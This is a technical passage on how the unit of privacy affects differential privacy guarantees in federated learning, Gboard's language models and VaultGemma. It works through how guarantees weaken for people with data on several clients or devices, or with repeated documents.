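Marathe and Kanani originally argued that subjects with data at several clients would keep the same guarantee, since every batch at every client carries enough noise to hide them. The 2022 paper withdraws this claim. If 16 clients each send an update containing the same faint trace of a subject, averaging the updates leaves the trace the same size but cuts the noise to a quarter, so the ratio of trace to noise is four times as high as in a single update. Marathe and colleagues call this "horizontal composition".

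To compensate, they divided the number of rounds by the square root of the number of clients, going from 100 to 25 on the handwriting data. That cut looks too small. The strength of the evidence, measured by the Gaussian μ, grows with the square root of the number of noisy releases, so offsetting 16 times as many releases requires a sixteenth of the rounds, or about six. With 25 rounds, a subject with data at all 16 clients has a μ about twice as high as the budget assumes, which raises ε from 4 to about 9. The accuracy figures in the table are therefore too optimistic for a true ε of 4.

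Even with the right number of rounds, each client in this approach uses a full clipping bound, and everyone must account for the largest number of clients that might share a subject. ULDP-FL avoids this drawback, but this approach never requires clients to match their subjects' identities.

### Gboard and the owner of two phones

Google's keyboard, Gboard, trains small language models on users' phones to suggest the next word and rank possible words as they type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models. By then, every neural network that predicted the next word in Gboard had a formal differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for launching any new neural language model in Gboard.

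Google has little control over which phones are available in a given round, so it could not rely on random sampling to save privacy budget. It used DP-FTRL, a training algorithm that doesn't need secret or uniform sampling. DP-FTRL adds noise to running totals of the updates, arranged in a tree so that each total needs only a few noise terms. The guarantee depends on how many times one device can take part and on the gap between those rounds, which a timer on each phone enforces. With about a million devices and 6,500 in each round, the gap can be at most 153 rounds, so in 3,000 rounds a device could take part about 20 times.

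The privacy unit is the device, and Xu and colleagues state the guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, with its parameter ρ between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$. For a person with $k$ devices, ρ becomes $k^2\rho$. With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, this gives:

| Devices with one owner | ε for ρ = 0.2 | ε for ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
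| 2 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 58.7 |

The strictest models give a person with one phone a meaningful guarantee, and the loosest give a weak one. A second device roughly doubles ε, partly because the timer that limits how often a device takes part runs separately on each one. These figures are worst cases, which assume that both devices take part as often as the rules allow and push the model in the same direction.

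Each guarantee also covers only one model, so if the same phone helps to train one model that predicts words and another that ranks them, the two values of ρ add up. When a family shares a tablet, the device's guarantee covers everyone who types on it.

As in DP-FedAvg, the server adds the noise, so users have to trust Google to follow the procedure. Two of the models also used secure aggregation. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expect trusted execution environments to matter more as the keyboard adopts generative models.

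### VaultGemma and the author of many documents

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in 2025, had no clients. Google trained it centrally, with differential privacy from the first step, on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

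A sequence can hold several short documents or only part of a long one, because the program packs and splits documents to train efficiently. The mixture also repeats some documents, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit.

Someone who contributed only one short, unrepeated page can therefore rely on the stated figures. If the page appears seven times, group privacy gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. For someone with 12 sequences in the data, δ reaches about 0.46, and with 13 it exceeds 1, so the published ε and δ no longer guarantee that person anything. A writer can reach 13 sequences with about 10,000 words, or with a single 1,500-word article that the training mixture repeats seven times.

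The stated δ also looks high for the number of units. The training data has 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of sequences, which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ here, but the stated δ is slightly above that.

The paper's introduction describes differential privacy as limiting the influence of any single document or user, but the paper's guarantee doesn't support this for a long document or a prolific author. Sinha and colleagues do disclose the packing and the repeats. They also publish the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps, which readers can use to run the tighter group-privacy calculation that accounts for sampling.

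The VaultGemma report tested for memorisation on about a million training samples. Given 50 tokens of each, VaultGemma never produced the next 50, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test doesn't measure whether someone could recognise that a particular author's work was in the training data.

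Protecting even this small unit reduced accuracy considerably. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of similar size and 6% for the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. When Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles, VaultGemma and the GPT-2 model made fewer well-supported claims than the non-private Gemma models. Protecting all of an author's text would need even more noise, and someone would first have to identify who wrote each web page.

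### Stating the unit

NIST's 2025 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) treats the unit of privacy as part of the guarantee. It arranges what an evaluator should check in a pyramid, with the unit at the top beside ε.

For the strictest invoice model, a complete privacy statement would give δ as 0.00001 and name the protected unit as all invoices from one provider at one company. It would also give both values of ε, which are 1 if nobody knows which companies took part in each round and about 2.8 if someone does.
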